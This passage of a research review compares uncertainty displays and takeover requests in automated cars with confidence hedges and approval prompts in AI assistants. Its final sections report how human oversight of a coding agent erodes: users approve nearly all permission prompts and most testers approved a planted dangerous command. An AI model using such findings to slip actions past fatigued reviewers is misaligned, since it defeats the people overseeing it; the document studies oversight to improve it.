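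Drivers may still not respond to a display at the edge of their vision. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 215 drivers in Australia. The drivers watched one-minute documentaries on a simulated head-up display, a transparent image in front of the road, while the car drove itself for about 14 minutes. One group saw bars beside the film that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a second group, the message "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty passed a threshold, while the sound continued. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the film.

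The average time that drivers spent looking at the film, in seconds, was as follows.

| Group | Whole drive | Only the stretches when every group had a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Film only | 473 | 430 |
| Film with bars | 512 | 465 |
| Film with interruptions | 376 | 352 |
| Film with bars and interruptions | 355 | 332 |

The bars alone did not get drivers to look at the road more. Drivers who had them watched the film slightly longer than those with no display, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The interruptions did reduce viewing, and not only because they hid the film. Both interruption groups still looked at the film significantly less than the film-only group when the interrupted stretches are excluded (right-hand column). Adding the bars to the interruptions made no significant difference to viewing time.

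Gerber and colleagues also overlaid the drivers' gazes on the video of the drive and compared the groups in slow motion. Drivers who had only the bars seemed late to look at a pedestrian about to step into the road. This is one researcher's reading of a heat map, so it is weaker evidence than the viewing times, but it is consistent with them.

Drivers responded to the heart but not to the bars. Gerber and colleagues propose that the bars were only a soft suggestion, which left the decision to people who were busy enjoying a film. The search puzzle in Kunze and colleagues' study was presumably easier to put down. Experience may matter at least as much. Kunze and colleagues' drivers had spent 30 to 40 minutes in practice scenarios with several emergency manoeuvres, so they knew what a failure was like. Gerber and colleagues' drivers saw a demonstration of a takeover request while the car waited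 at a traffic light, but never had to take over during the drive, so a red bar had no consequences for them.

Because the study had no takeover, it also can't show whether the interruptions made anyone safer. It recorded where people looked, but the film was partly transparent, so a driver who seemed to be watching it could have been looking through it at the road. Drivers in all four groups spotted about the same number of the road signs they had to watch for. The interruptions did not significantly reduce what people remembered of the films or how usable they found the system, which is encouraging for designers who worry about annoying their users.

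### Passing on a vague signal or keeping quiet

When a system has only imprecise information, its designer may have to choose between passing it on and waiting until it is certain. Krüger and colleagues tested this with 14 people who steered a simulated car themselves through fog that limited their view to 33 metres, about one second's driving at the target speed of 120 kilometres an hour. Each wore a belt with 16 small motors. When another vehicle was on course to hit the car within nine seconds, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from, more strongly as it got closer.

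In one condition, the car's sensors could tell whether a vehicle was ahead or behind but not which lane it was in, so the vibration swept back and forth across the part of the waist that represented both lanes. In another, the sensors had the same limitation, but the belt stayed still until the other vehicle came within 33 metres and the car could identify its lane. Driessen (2019), in an earlier thesis also called *Feeling Uncertain*, describes this version as a conservative system that informs the driver only above a certain confidence level.

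The vague signal was clearly better than no signal. The minimum time to a collision averaged 2.59 seconds with the vague signal and 1.24 seconds with none. An exact signal, which the belt could give when the sensors worked perfectly, raised the average to 3.92 seconds. Drivers also reported a lower workload with the vague signal than with none. They rated the vague and exact signals about equally useful, although the exact one kept them considerably safer, so usefulness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

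Two features of the experiment favoured the vague signal. First, it was vague only about the lane, and always correctly indicated whether the vehicle was in front or behind and how soon it would arrive. Second, the silent belt gave no signal until drivers could see the vehicle for themselves, so its information was of little use by then. A belt with a lower threshold for signalling would have been a stronger comparison. In rain that impaired the sensors but not the drivers' view, the vague signal made no significant difference to workload or satisfaction.

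Krüger and colleagues call the sweeping vibration implicit because it expresses uncertainty by being less specific. The heart and the face are explicit because they signal uncertainty separately from any information about the road. An assistant could tell the tenant "sixty days, but I'm not sure", which is explicit, or "thirty to sixty days, depending on the city", which is implicit. The second answer is quicker to act on because it also shows which part is in doubt.

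### Why trust rose in one study and fell in another

The face raised trust, while the seven bars lowered it. Later work has not resolved the conflict, and *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) still cites the two results side by side. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues also found lower trust when uncertainty was shown, as bars or percentages, than when it was not.

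Average trust may depend partly on how much of the drive takes place in poor conditions. Suppose drivers without a display rate their trust at 70 per cent throughout, while drivers with one rate it at 75 per cent in clear air and 35 per cent in fog. If nine-tenths of the drive is clear, the drivers with the display average 71 per cent, slightly more than those without it. If half the drive is foggy, they average only 55 per cent, even though the display and their reactions to it are the same. Helldin and colleagues' drivers travelled through snow and may have spent much of the time looking at half-empty bars. The face appeared only in unclear situations, so it did nothing to lower drivers' trust during the rest of the drive.

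People may also interpret questions about trust differently. Some may rate the car's ability to drive the next stretch of road, and a display of high uncertainty should lower that rating. Others may rate the system as a whole, including whether it discloses its limits, and a car that displays its uncertainty may well deserve a higher rating for that. This would explain why Beller and colleagues found that drivers were more aware that the automation could fail and also trusted it more.

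A face might simply be more likeable than a set of bars. Kunze and colleagues expected a similar effect from the heartbeat, but drivers who had it did not trust the car significantly more in clear air. The researchers point to earlier work in which only easily recognised human features, such as faces, had this effect, so likeability could still explain the result for the face.

Another reason for the lower trust in Helldin and colleagues' study, according to Jansen and colleagues, is that bars show that the car is uncertain without showing why. This is a reasonable concern about abstract displays, but it doesn't explain the conflict very well, since a confused face doesn't give a reason either.

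Neither result alone shows better trust calibration, because a rise or fall in trust is an improvement only if it brings trust closer to the right level. Helldin and colleagues interpreted the fall as a sign of better calibration. In their review of earlier work, Krüger and colleagues cite both the face and the bars as making calibration more appropriate, although trust rose with the face and fell with the bars. Both displays could have improved calibration, but only if drivers without the face trusted their car too little and drivers without the bars trusted theirs too much, which average ratings cannot establish.

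The heartbeat results are more informative, because trust went down when the signal showed more uncertainty and up when it showed less. In Lee and See's terms, this is evidence of better resolution. It does not show calibration, because the automation failed only once, in the thickest fog. We don't know how often the simulated car would have failed at 80 or 110 beats a minute, so we can't say how far trust should have dropped at those signal levels. If the car would have handled moderate fog without failing, the drivers who trusted it less there were wrong to do so. Testing calibration would require many drives at each signal level, with a known failure rate for each, and a comparison of that rate with how closely people supervised the car.

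Trust may also change with time. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people in the United States watch eight-minute driving videos twice a day for three days. Real computer-vision models coloured the vehicles, pedestrians and signs and predicted which pedestrians would cross, sometimes making mistakes. Average trust rose from 3.43 to 3.92 out of 5 between the first day and the third, which suggests people can get used to seeing an imperfect system's errors without losing trust in it. But everyone saw the coloured overlay, so the rise may only reflect familiarity with the car or the route. The viewers also could not intervene, so the study does not show whether higher trust would have made them supervise less.

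### How far to rely on these results

The improvement in time to collision is the most consistent finding, since it appeared with the face, the heart and the belt. Its size is much less certain. Kunze and colleagues had 17 drivers in each group, and the average difference of 1.1 seconds has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. A gain of 0.1 seconds would hardly matter on the road, while 2.1 seconds would prevent many crashes. The belt study had only 14 drivers, 13 of them men and none older than 41, but each was tested in every condition, which makes the comparison more precise.

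The drives were also short and unusually eventful. A 20-minute drive soon after emergency training is a poor guide to how a commuter will behave on the hundredth trip, when the indicator's heart may have been beating slowly for months and the driver may have stopped looking at it. Every driver in the fog study met the same levels of fog in the same order, with the worst near the end, so fatigue and familiarity could have affected the results. In the belt study, 14 vehicles approached the driver in quick succession, and Krüger and colleagues accept that the benefit might not last if warnings were rarer.

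The displayed heart rate always matched the fog, so the fog study also can't show what happens when the car fails while the display is at 50 beats a minute. Drivers who have learned to relax at that rate might do worse than drivers who never had an indicator.

### What to test on assistants

Several levels of confidence may be more useful than one warning. Drivers in the fog study behaved differently in light, moderate and thick fog, and an on/off symbol could not have produced those differences. However, Kunze and colleagues compared their four-level heart with no display, and the single face helped drivers too. It would be easy to compare the two designs directly in an assistant. One group of users could see answers marked with three levels of confidence while another saw the same answers either flagged or unflagged, and researchers could count the errors each group caught.

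A display of this kind should also be worth the attention it takes. The clearest way to measure that attention is to test the display with answers that are all correct, where checking brings no benefit. If people read more slowly or take in less of the content when every sentence has a confidence figure beside it, the display is distracting them, just as the calm heart distracted drivers, who solved fewer puzzles. Marking only the doubtful parts would distract users less, although they might then assume everything unmarked is safe.

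Researchers should look first at whether behaviour varies with the signal, and only then at average trust. If users check 10 per cent of an assistant's high-confidence answers and 60 per cent of its low-confidence ones, they are using the display. If a display instead raises checking from 20 to 40 per cent at every level of confidence, it has only made people more suspicious, and they will spend much of the extra effort on answers that were right.

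## What users do with confidence shown in an assistant's answers

Drivers in the fog study trusted the car less and watched the road more as the heartbeat on the display sped up. People also doubt an assistant's answers more when the wording is uncertain. But they often doubt right answers along with wrong ones, and some displays have led them to agree with the assistant more or check its answers less.

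### A hedge in front of a medical answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that a quick search would not settle. Three of the four groups also got answers with links from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The third group saw no hedges, and the fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

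When the AI's answers had no hedges, people agreed with it 80.9 per cent of the time and got 63.9 per cent of the questions right. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8 per cent and raised accuracy to 72.8 per cent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but neither effect was statistically significant. People without the AI got 74.2 per cent right, so the first-person hedges roughly undid the harm of an assistant that was wrong half the time.

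Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges presumably worked because people who saw them looked for better evidence. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34.1 per cent of hedged answers and 23.0 per cent of unhedged ones.

First-person hedges did not end overreliance, as people still went along with wrong answers that carried one 48 per cent of the time. The hedges may have made people more careful with the other answers, since this group rejected 43.6 per cent of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw one. That is the opposite of the implied truth effect, although Kim and colleagues' analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory.

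The same figures can be used to estimate roughly when hedging helps. A first-person hedge raised users' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the assistant's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right, so it helps only if more than about 26 per cent of the hedged answers are wrong. For the impersonal hedge, which lowered accuracy on right answers much more, the threshold is about 43 per cent. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time would therefore reduce users' accuracy by hedging at random. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of the answers flagged by the error detector were wrong, which is enough to justify the first-person hedge but not the impersonal one.

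### Agreeing less, rejecting errors and checking more

People can agree with an assistant less often, reject more of its wrong answers, or check its answers more without making better decisions. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The invented counts below compare three versions of this assistant.

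| | No hedges | Hedge on every answer | Hedge on likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Total agreement | 92 | 76 | 83 |
| Answers checked | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 87 |

When every answer carries a hedge, people agree with 16 fewer answers, check four times as often and accept half as many wrong answers. But they also reject eight more right answers, so they make no more correct decisions than before. If each check takes two minutes, the extra checking takes an hour. An experimenter who measured only agreement, only overreliance or only checking would report a success.

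Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated right and wrong outputs in this way. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each of the system's moves, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. The system had picked the right piece 36 per cent of the time.

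| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

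The description helped even without a hedge, because people could compare the piece with the one they had asked for. Well-aimed hedges helped further and caused people to reject only a few right moves. But the researchers had placed those hedges using an answer key, which no real assistant has. On these moves, the model's own uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. Compared with the description alone, hedges based on that uncertainty reduced acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones. With 36 per cent of moves right, people would decide correctly about 56 per cent of the time with the description alone and 54 per cent with these hedges added.

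*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the usual AUROC of confidence signals on realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. Most assistants that base their hedges on such signals should therefore do better than the model did in the puzzle, though worse than hedges based on the answer key. The participants were also judging recordings, so their choices did not affect the game. People affected by the result might have asked more questions.

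### What the model knows and what the reader picks up

Even a good internal confidence signal is useless if the reader can't detect it in the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that signal is lost. Across the main experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

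When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing, while the models' own probabilities had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers' estimates were also further from the true accuracy than the models' were, on multiple-choice questions mainly because readers were too confident.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanation and the wording, which was "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each step towards "I am sure". It also rose with longer explanations, although these did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Three paragraphs of reasoning after a hedge may therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

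The researchers estimated the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right from wrong answers better than with the ordinary explanations. The result is promising, but it only simulates honest wording, because every participant also saw mismatched wording. People might learn to rely more on an assistant's wording if it always matched the model's confidence.

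Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement, but it did not improve the answers they chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy. A driver who looks up can usually see the hazard and knows how to steer, but someone who learns that an answer about contract law is doubtful may have no better answer.

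*When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects on belief in a far larger sample. Each of the 5,151 American AI users in the study saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. The screenshot had a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, source icons alone, or no indicator.

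Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. This small gap did not differ significantly between kinds of indicator, even though the percentage indicator showed either 85 or 30 per cent. Taken literally, 30 per cent means the answer is probably wrong. The type of indicator had a small effect on trust, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

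Only one of the two experiments let people compare levels of confidence, which could explain the gap. Steyvers and colleagues' readers saw all three levels many times, so they could tell what a low one looked like. The drivers in the fog study likewise had time to learn what a slow heartbeat and a fast one meant. Warren and colleagues' participants saw a single level once. Warren and colleagues also measured only what people thought of the chatbot, so their experiment doesn't show whether a low-confidence label would have stopped anyone from taking the wrong dose.

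### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

A single hedge does not show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, and let them follow links or search the web. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. A fourth saw the words shaded in red, with darker shading for less probable words.

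| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy. The word marks raised overall agreement from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, the only significant change in agreement. The increase was about the same for right and wrong answers, so accepting more wrong answers cancelled the benefit of accepting more right ones. Results were worst with the bar for the whole answer, where users accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

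One possible reason that marks of doubt make people agree more is that readers assume the unmarked words have been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026) raises this risk for any partly highlighted answer.

The marks may also have been in the wrong places. Villavicencio and colleagues marked words by their raw probability, so a word could turn red just because the model might have phrased it differently. Readers who see harmless words in red may learn to ignore the colour. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

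The evidence that marking individual words raises agreement is modest. Each group had 48 people, and the three displays differed in appearance and in how they estimated uncertainty, as well as in level of detail. Warren and colleagues cite another experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. A display that marked whole claims, using a signal that tracks factual errors, might do better than either.

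### Confident wording in different languages

How people respond to a hedge also depends on how common hedges are in the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants read hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI response, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer themselves. All of them also did the task in English.

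Participants relied on responses with emphatic openings 66 per cent of the time in English, 55 in French, 62 in German and 79 in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but this may not make it safer, because the same people who took a hedge seriously in English were more willing to rely on a hedged response in Japanese. A phrase that developers test on English speakers may be a much weaker warning once translated.

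Rathi and colleagues estimate how often people would rely on a wrong emphatic answer by multiplying how often they rely on emphatic wording by how often emphatic answers are wrong. For GPT-4o this gives 0.66 × 0.11, or about 7.5 per cent, in English and 0.79 × 0.15, or 11.7 per cent, in Japanese. The figures are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions and multiplying them assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as right ones. They also apply only to emphatic answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese, so they don't show that Japanese users accept more wrong answers overall.

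Removing emphatic words would not solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues report earlier findings that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes that people take unhedged statements as confident. An answer without confidence wording is therefore still a confidence display, usually of high confidence.

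### How the driving lessons hold up

Users' behaviour varies with an assistant's confidence signal, as drivers' behaviour did with the heartbeat. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedged answers led people to search the web more and agree with the answers less, and Steyvers and colleagues' readers adjusted their confidence at every step. But the heartbeat always matched the fog, while Kim and colleagues' hedges were random and the scores in the study of medical answers were often too confident. Some participants in the medical study noticed that the stated certainty did not always match the quality of the answers. It is partly reasonable to ignore such a signal, so weak responses to it don't show that people would ignore an accurate one.

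There is less evidence that more levels help. Readers can distinguish three levels of wording, but none of these experiments compared three levels with a single warning and counted the errors people caught. Trust was slightly lower with Warren and colleagues' percentages than with their simple labels, but each participant saw only one value, so the extra precision couldn't help them. Villavicencio and colleagues' finer displays showed where the doubt lay, which is a matter of what Lee and See call specificity, whereas adding levels changes resolution.

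Both kinds of display take effort, but in different ways. The heart display took up drivers' attention even in clear air. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in the time people took with and without their displays, so reading the marks seems to have taken little effort. However, none of the experiments isolated that effort by using only correct answers, and readers distracted by the marks may take in less without taking longer.

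Checking an assistant's answer takes longer than checking the road, where a driver can see most of what matters in a glance of about a second. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about two minutes on each question with the AI and just over one and a half minutes without it, so reading an answer and deciding whether to believe it took longer than starting from scratch. An impersonal hedge added about 23 seconds. Checking may still fail. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants reported careful web searches and great confidence but got half the questions wrong.

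Checking takes time, so people check only some answers. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 14 said they always verified answers and 39 said they never did. One interviewee clicked on sources without reading them when in a rush. A driver has little reason to skip a glance, but an assistant's user may notice a hedge, believe it and still decide not to spend two minutes checking the answer.

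Making answers easier to check might then help more than improving the warnings. In a test with 63 students, *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the facts an answer relied on helped people verify it faster. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which readers can spot without leaving the page. The description of the puzzle piece worked similarly because it gave people something to compare with their own instruction.

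When checking takes a lot of effort, people may rely on the confidence display instead. Helldin and colleagues' drivers did this with the seven-bar display, and still took over faster. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram of reasoning steps also reduced checking, but without a matching benefit. With the diagram, people clicked on links for 31.8 per cent of questions and searched the web for 24.7 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent and 34.2 per cent with no display. They checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers.

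Skipping searches may have been less careless than it sounds. With the diagram, people searched the web for 15.7 per cent of the questions the AI got right and 33.9 per cent of those it got wrong, so most of the searches they skipped were probably ones they didn't need. But they got no more questions right, and the confidence percentages in the diagram came from the same model as the answers. It is also unclear whether those percentages caused the drop in searches. One participant with the diagram gave a different reason for not checking, saying that the AI had summarised all the key information. Showing another group the same diagram without its percentages would help show whether people relied on the confidence scores or only on the tidy layout.

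## When a car or an AI agent should interrupt its user

A confidence display leaves users to decide when to check, and busy users often don't check. The system can interrupt them instead. A car under conditional automation does this with a takeover request, and an AI agent does it by pausing to ask a question or get approval for an action. An interruption can help only if the system detects its own limits, which the Teslas in NHTSA's crash investigation often failed to do in time. Even a timely interruption works only if the user understands the problem and responds well.

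### From the warning to the driver's action

A car is driving itself at 110 kilometres an hour while the driver reads on a phone. The car detects roadworks it can't handle and sounds a warning. The driver has to look up, work out what is happening and decide whether to brake or change lanes. The driver also has to put down the phone, take hold of the wheel and find the pedals before doing either. The driver has to do all of this within the time budget, which runs from the warning to the moment the automation reaches its limit.

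Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies that had a total of 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the warning, or from the hazard if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 83 metres in 2.72 seconds.

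Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence on what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
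| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 s faster |

The last row rests on only a few studies, but it makes sense because a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a light on the dashboard. Holding the phone causes more delay than reading does. Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the warning.

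A driver facing a takeover for the first time would probably take longer than these averages. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and the averages exclude drivers who never reacted. However, only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and simulators could have made the averages longer, since people in no real danger have less reason to hurry.

### A fast takeover can be a bad one

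Drivers took longer to take over partly because they had more time. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seats before they take over, which does not make anyone less safe. Takeover times may largely reflect how urgent drivers think the situation is. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, although reactions slow as people get older.

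A short takeover time can be a sign of danger, because drivers react fastest when a crash is close. Several studies found quick responses that were hazardous, with severe braking or steering. Takeovers can also improve without getting much faster, as they did with the heartbeat display. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should give drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, and shouldn't necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

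The time a driver needs is less clear. One earlier review judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another suggested ten. Zhang and colleagues decline to name a figure, because their data are averages and crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

Researchers therefore also measure takeover quality, such as how close the car came to a collision, how sharply the driver braked or swerved, and how well the car kept its lane. Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, reviewed 25 simulator studies of what the car tells the driver before and during a takeover. They count 17 results in which a change to the interface made drivers significantly faster, three in which it made them slower and eight with no significant effect. (These add up to 28, although the review gives the total as 27.)

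In the three slower cases, researchers had added text, an icon or graphics on the windscreen to a warning that otherwise used only sound or vibration. Drivers presumably took time to read or interpret the addition. That delay could cause a crash if they had three seconds left, but if they had ten, it could mean that they understood the situation before acting. Takeover time alone doesn't show whether a delay was dangerous or useful. In another of the studies, drivers responded faster to warnings whose wording and vibration varied with urgency, but they drifted further within their lane afterwards and sometimes failed to take back control at all.

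### What the warning should contain

A sound gets drivers to look up, but they still have to work out what to do. Four of the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed tested augmented reality, which draws guidance onto the driver's view of the road. The guidance made no significant difference to how quickly drivers first intervened, but in all four studies they drove better afterwards.

One of these experiments put 25 drivers on course to hit a slower vehicle in 12 seconds. They had to change lanes if the next lane was clear and brake if it wasn't. One display marked the slower vehicle with a sphere, another coloured the road to show whether the next lane was available, and a third suggested the manoeuvre with an arrow. The coloured road and the arrow both helped drivers complete the manoeuvre sooner, and the arrow led to the quickest braking. Marking the vehicle did not help in this way,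 presumably because drivers could already see it and were unsure only about how to avoid it.

Suggesting an action is also risky, because people may follow the suggestion without checking it. In another of the four studies, some drivers saw a green path around the obstacle and others saw the dangerous area in red. The drivers who saw the green path all took much the same route. Of those who saw the red area, a quarter braked to a stop and stayed in their lane, and none of those who changed lanes checked the lane beside them. The green path worked better, but drivers who follow a path that closely would probably follow a wrong one too.

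Adding detail to a warning doesn't always improve situation awareness. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 people a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks. The car requested a takeover 11 seconds before the video ended. The most abstract warning showed only a request to take over and a countdown. A second version added the reason, a third showed details such as the distance and the speed limit, and the most specific also highlighted objects on the road. Each version came with and without a spoken message, which made eight groups, and a ninth group had no warning.

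The abstract warning made people feel better prepared. Those who saw it without speech rated the warning's sufficiency at 4.24 out of 5, compared with 2.36 in the group with no warning, and were more confident that they could have taken over. But they averaged only 1.16 correct answers to four factual questions about the scene, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.72 in the group with no warning. The difference was not significant, so the abstract warning may not have reduced awareness, but there is no evidence that it improved it.

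People given the most specific warnings scored significantly higher than those given abstract ones, at 1.72 without speech and 1.84 with it. However, the groups differed significantly on only one question, which asked for the speed limit, and the more detailed warnings displayed it. Of the 25 people who saw the third version without speech, 16 knew the limit, compared with two of the 25 who saw only the reason for the takeover. Those 16 may have remembered the number from the display without understanding the road any better. The participants also had nothing to do except watch the video, so the study may not apply to a driver who looks up from a phone.

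A car can also prepare the driver before it needs help. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a University of Toronto thesis, compared a takeover request six seconds before a failure with a continuous display of the automation's reliability. Only some of the failures had visible cues. Both displays improved takeovers compared with no display. When there were cues, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the continuous display than with the request. This fits the fog study, where drivers could also see the cause of the trouble.

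The results for failures without cues are harder to apply to real driving. An experimenter can easily give six seconds' notice of an invisible failure, but a real car can do so only if its sensors detect something the driver can't see.

### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

People who receive many false alarms may stop responding to real ones (the "cry wolf" effect). Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones, because most of the time nothing is wrong. If a car reaches a real limit in one minute out of every 1,000, and its detector catches every such minute but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the others, the driver gets about ten false alarms for each real one. Since this detector already catches every real limit, the ratio can improve only if it raises fewer false alarms.

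The takeover experiments provide little evidence on the effect of repeated false warnings, because Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which the driver had to take over. Repetition made those drivers faster, since real warnings gave them practice. Repeated false warnings teach people that nothing happens if they don't respond.

Coding agents provide more direct evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing these prompts on most plans with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of the prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But a prompt to approve a harmless command is much like a false alarm, and users saw dozens or hundreds of these prompts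 a day.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The cry-wolf effect would produce this decline, but there are other possible explanations. The testers may have been tired by then, and people who click without reading may get through more prompts. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them, so developers might protect their own projects more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert. Anthropic published the result to justify its new default, but even if the figure were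 three times the reported 13.6 per cent, people would still be approving most dangerous commands.

People seem to pay more attention to requests that are less frequent and more meaningful. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. The comparison with routine commands is imperfect, because users can reject a plan as a matter of taste but rarely have a reason to object to a routine command. Plans are also easier to judge than shell code, since users know what they wanted even if they can't tell what the code does.

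### How people oversee a coding agent

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts and more on interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates the new default, analysed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

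Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would put experienced users in much the same position as the driver of a partly automated car. But part of the increase in interruptions may come simply from switching off the approval prompts, because users then have to interrupt Claude to correct it, rather than waiting for the next prompt. Experienced users are also the people who chose to keep using the product, and they may have worked differently from the start.

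The figures also don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments, because nobody has counted the harmful actions that users watched without interrupting. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests useful supervision. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Watching also becomes less realistic as agents work for longer, because few people can follow a scrolling log closely for 45 minutes. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

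Claude also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), but also to clarify a vague request (13 per cent), to ask for missing passwords or access (12 per cent) and to get approval before acting (11 per cent).

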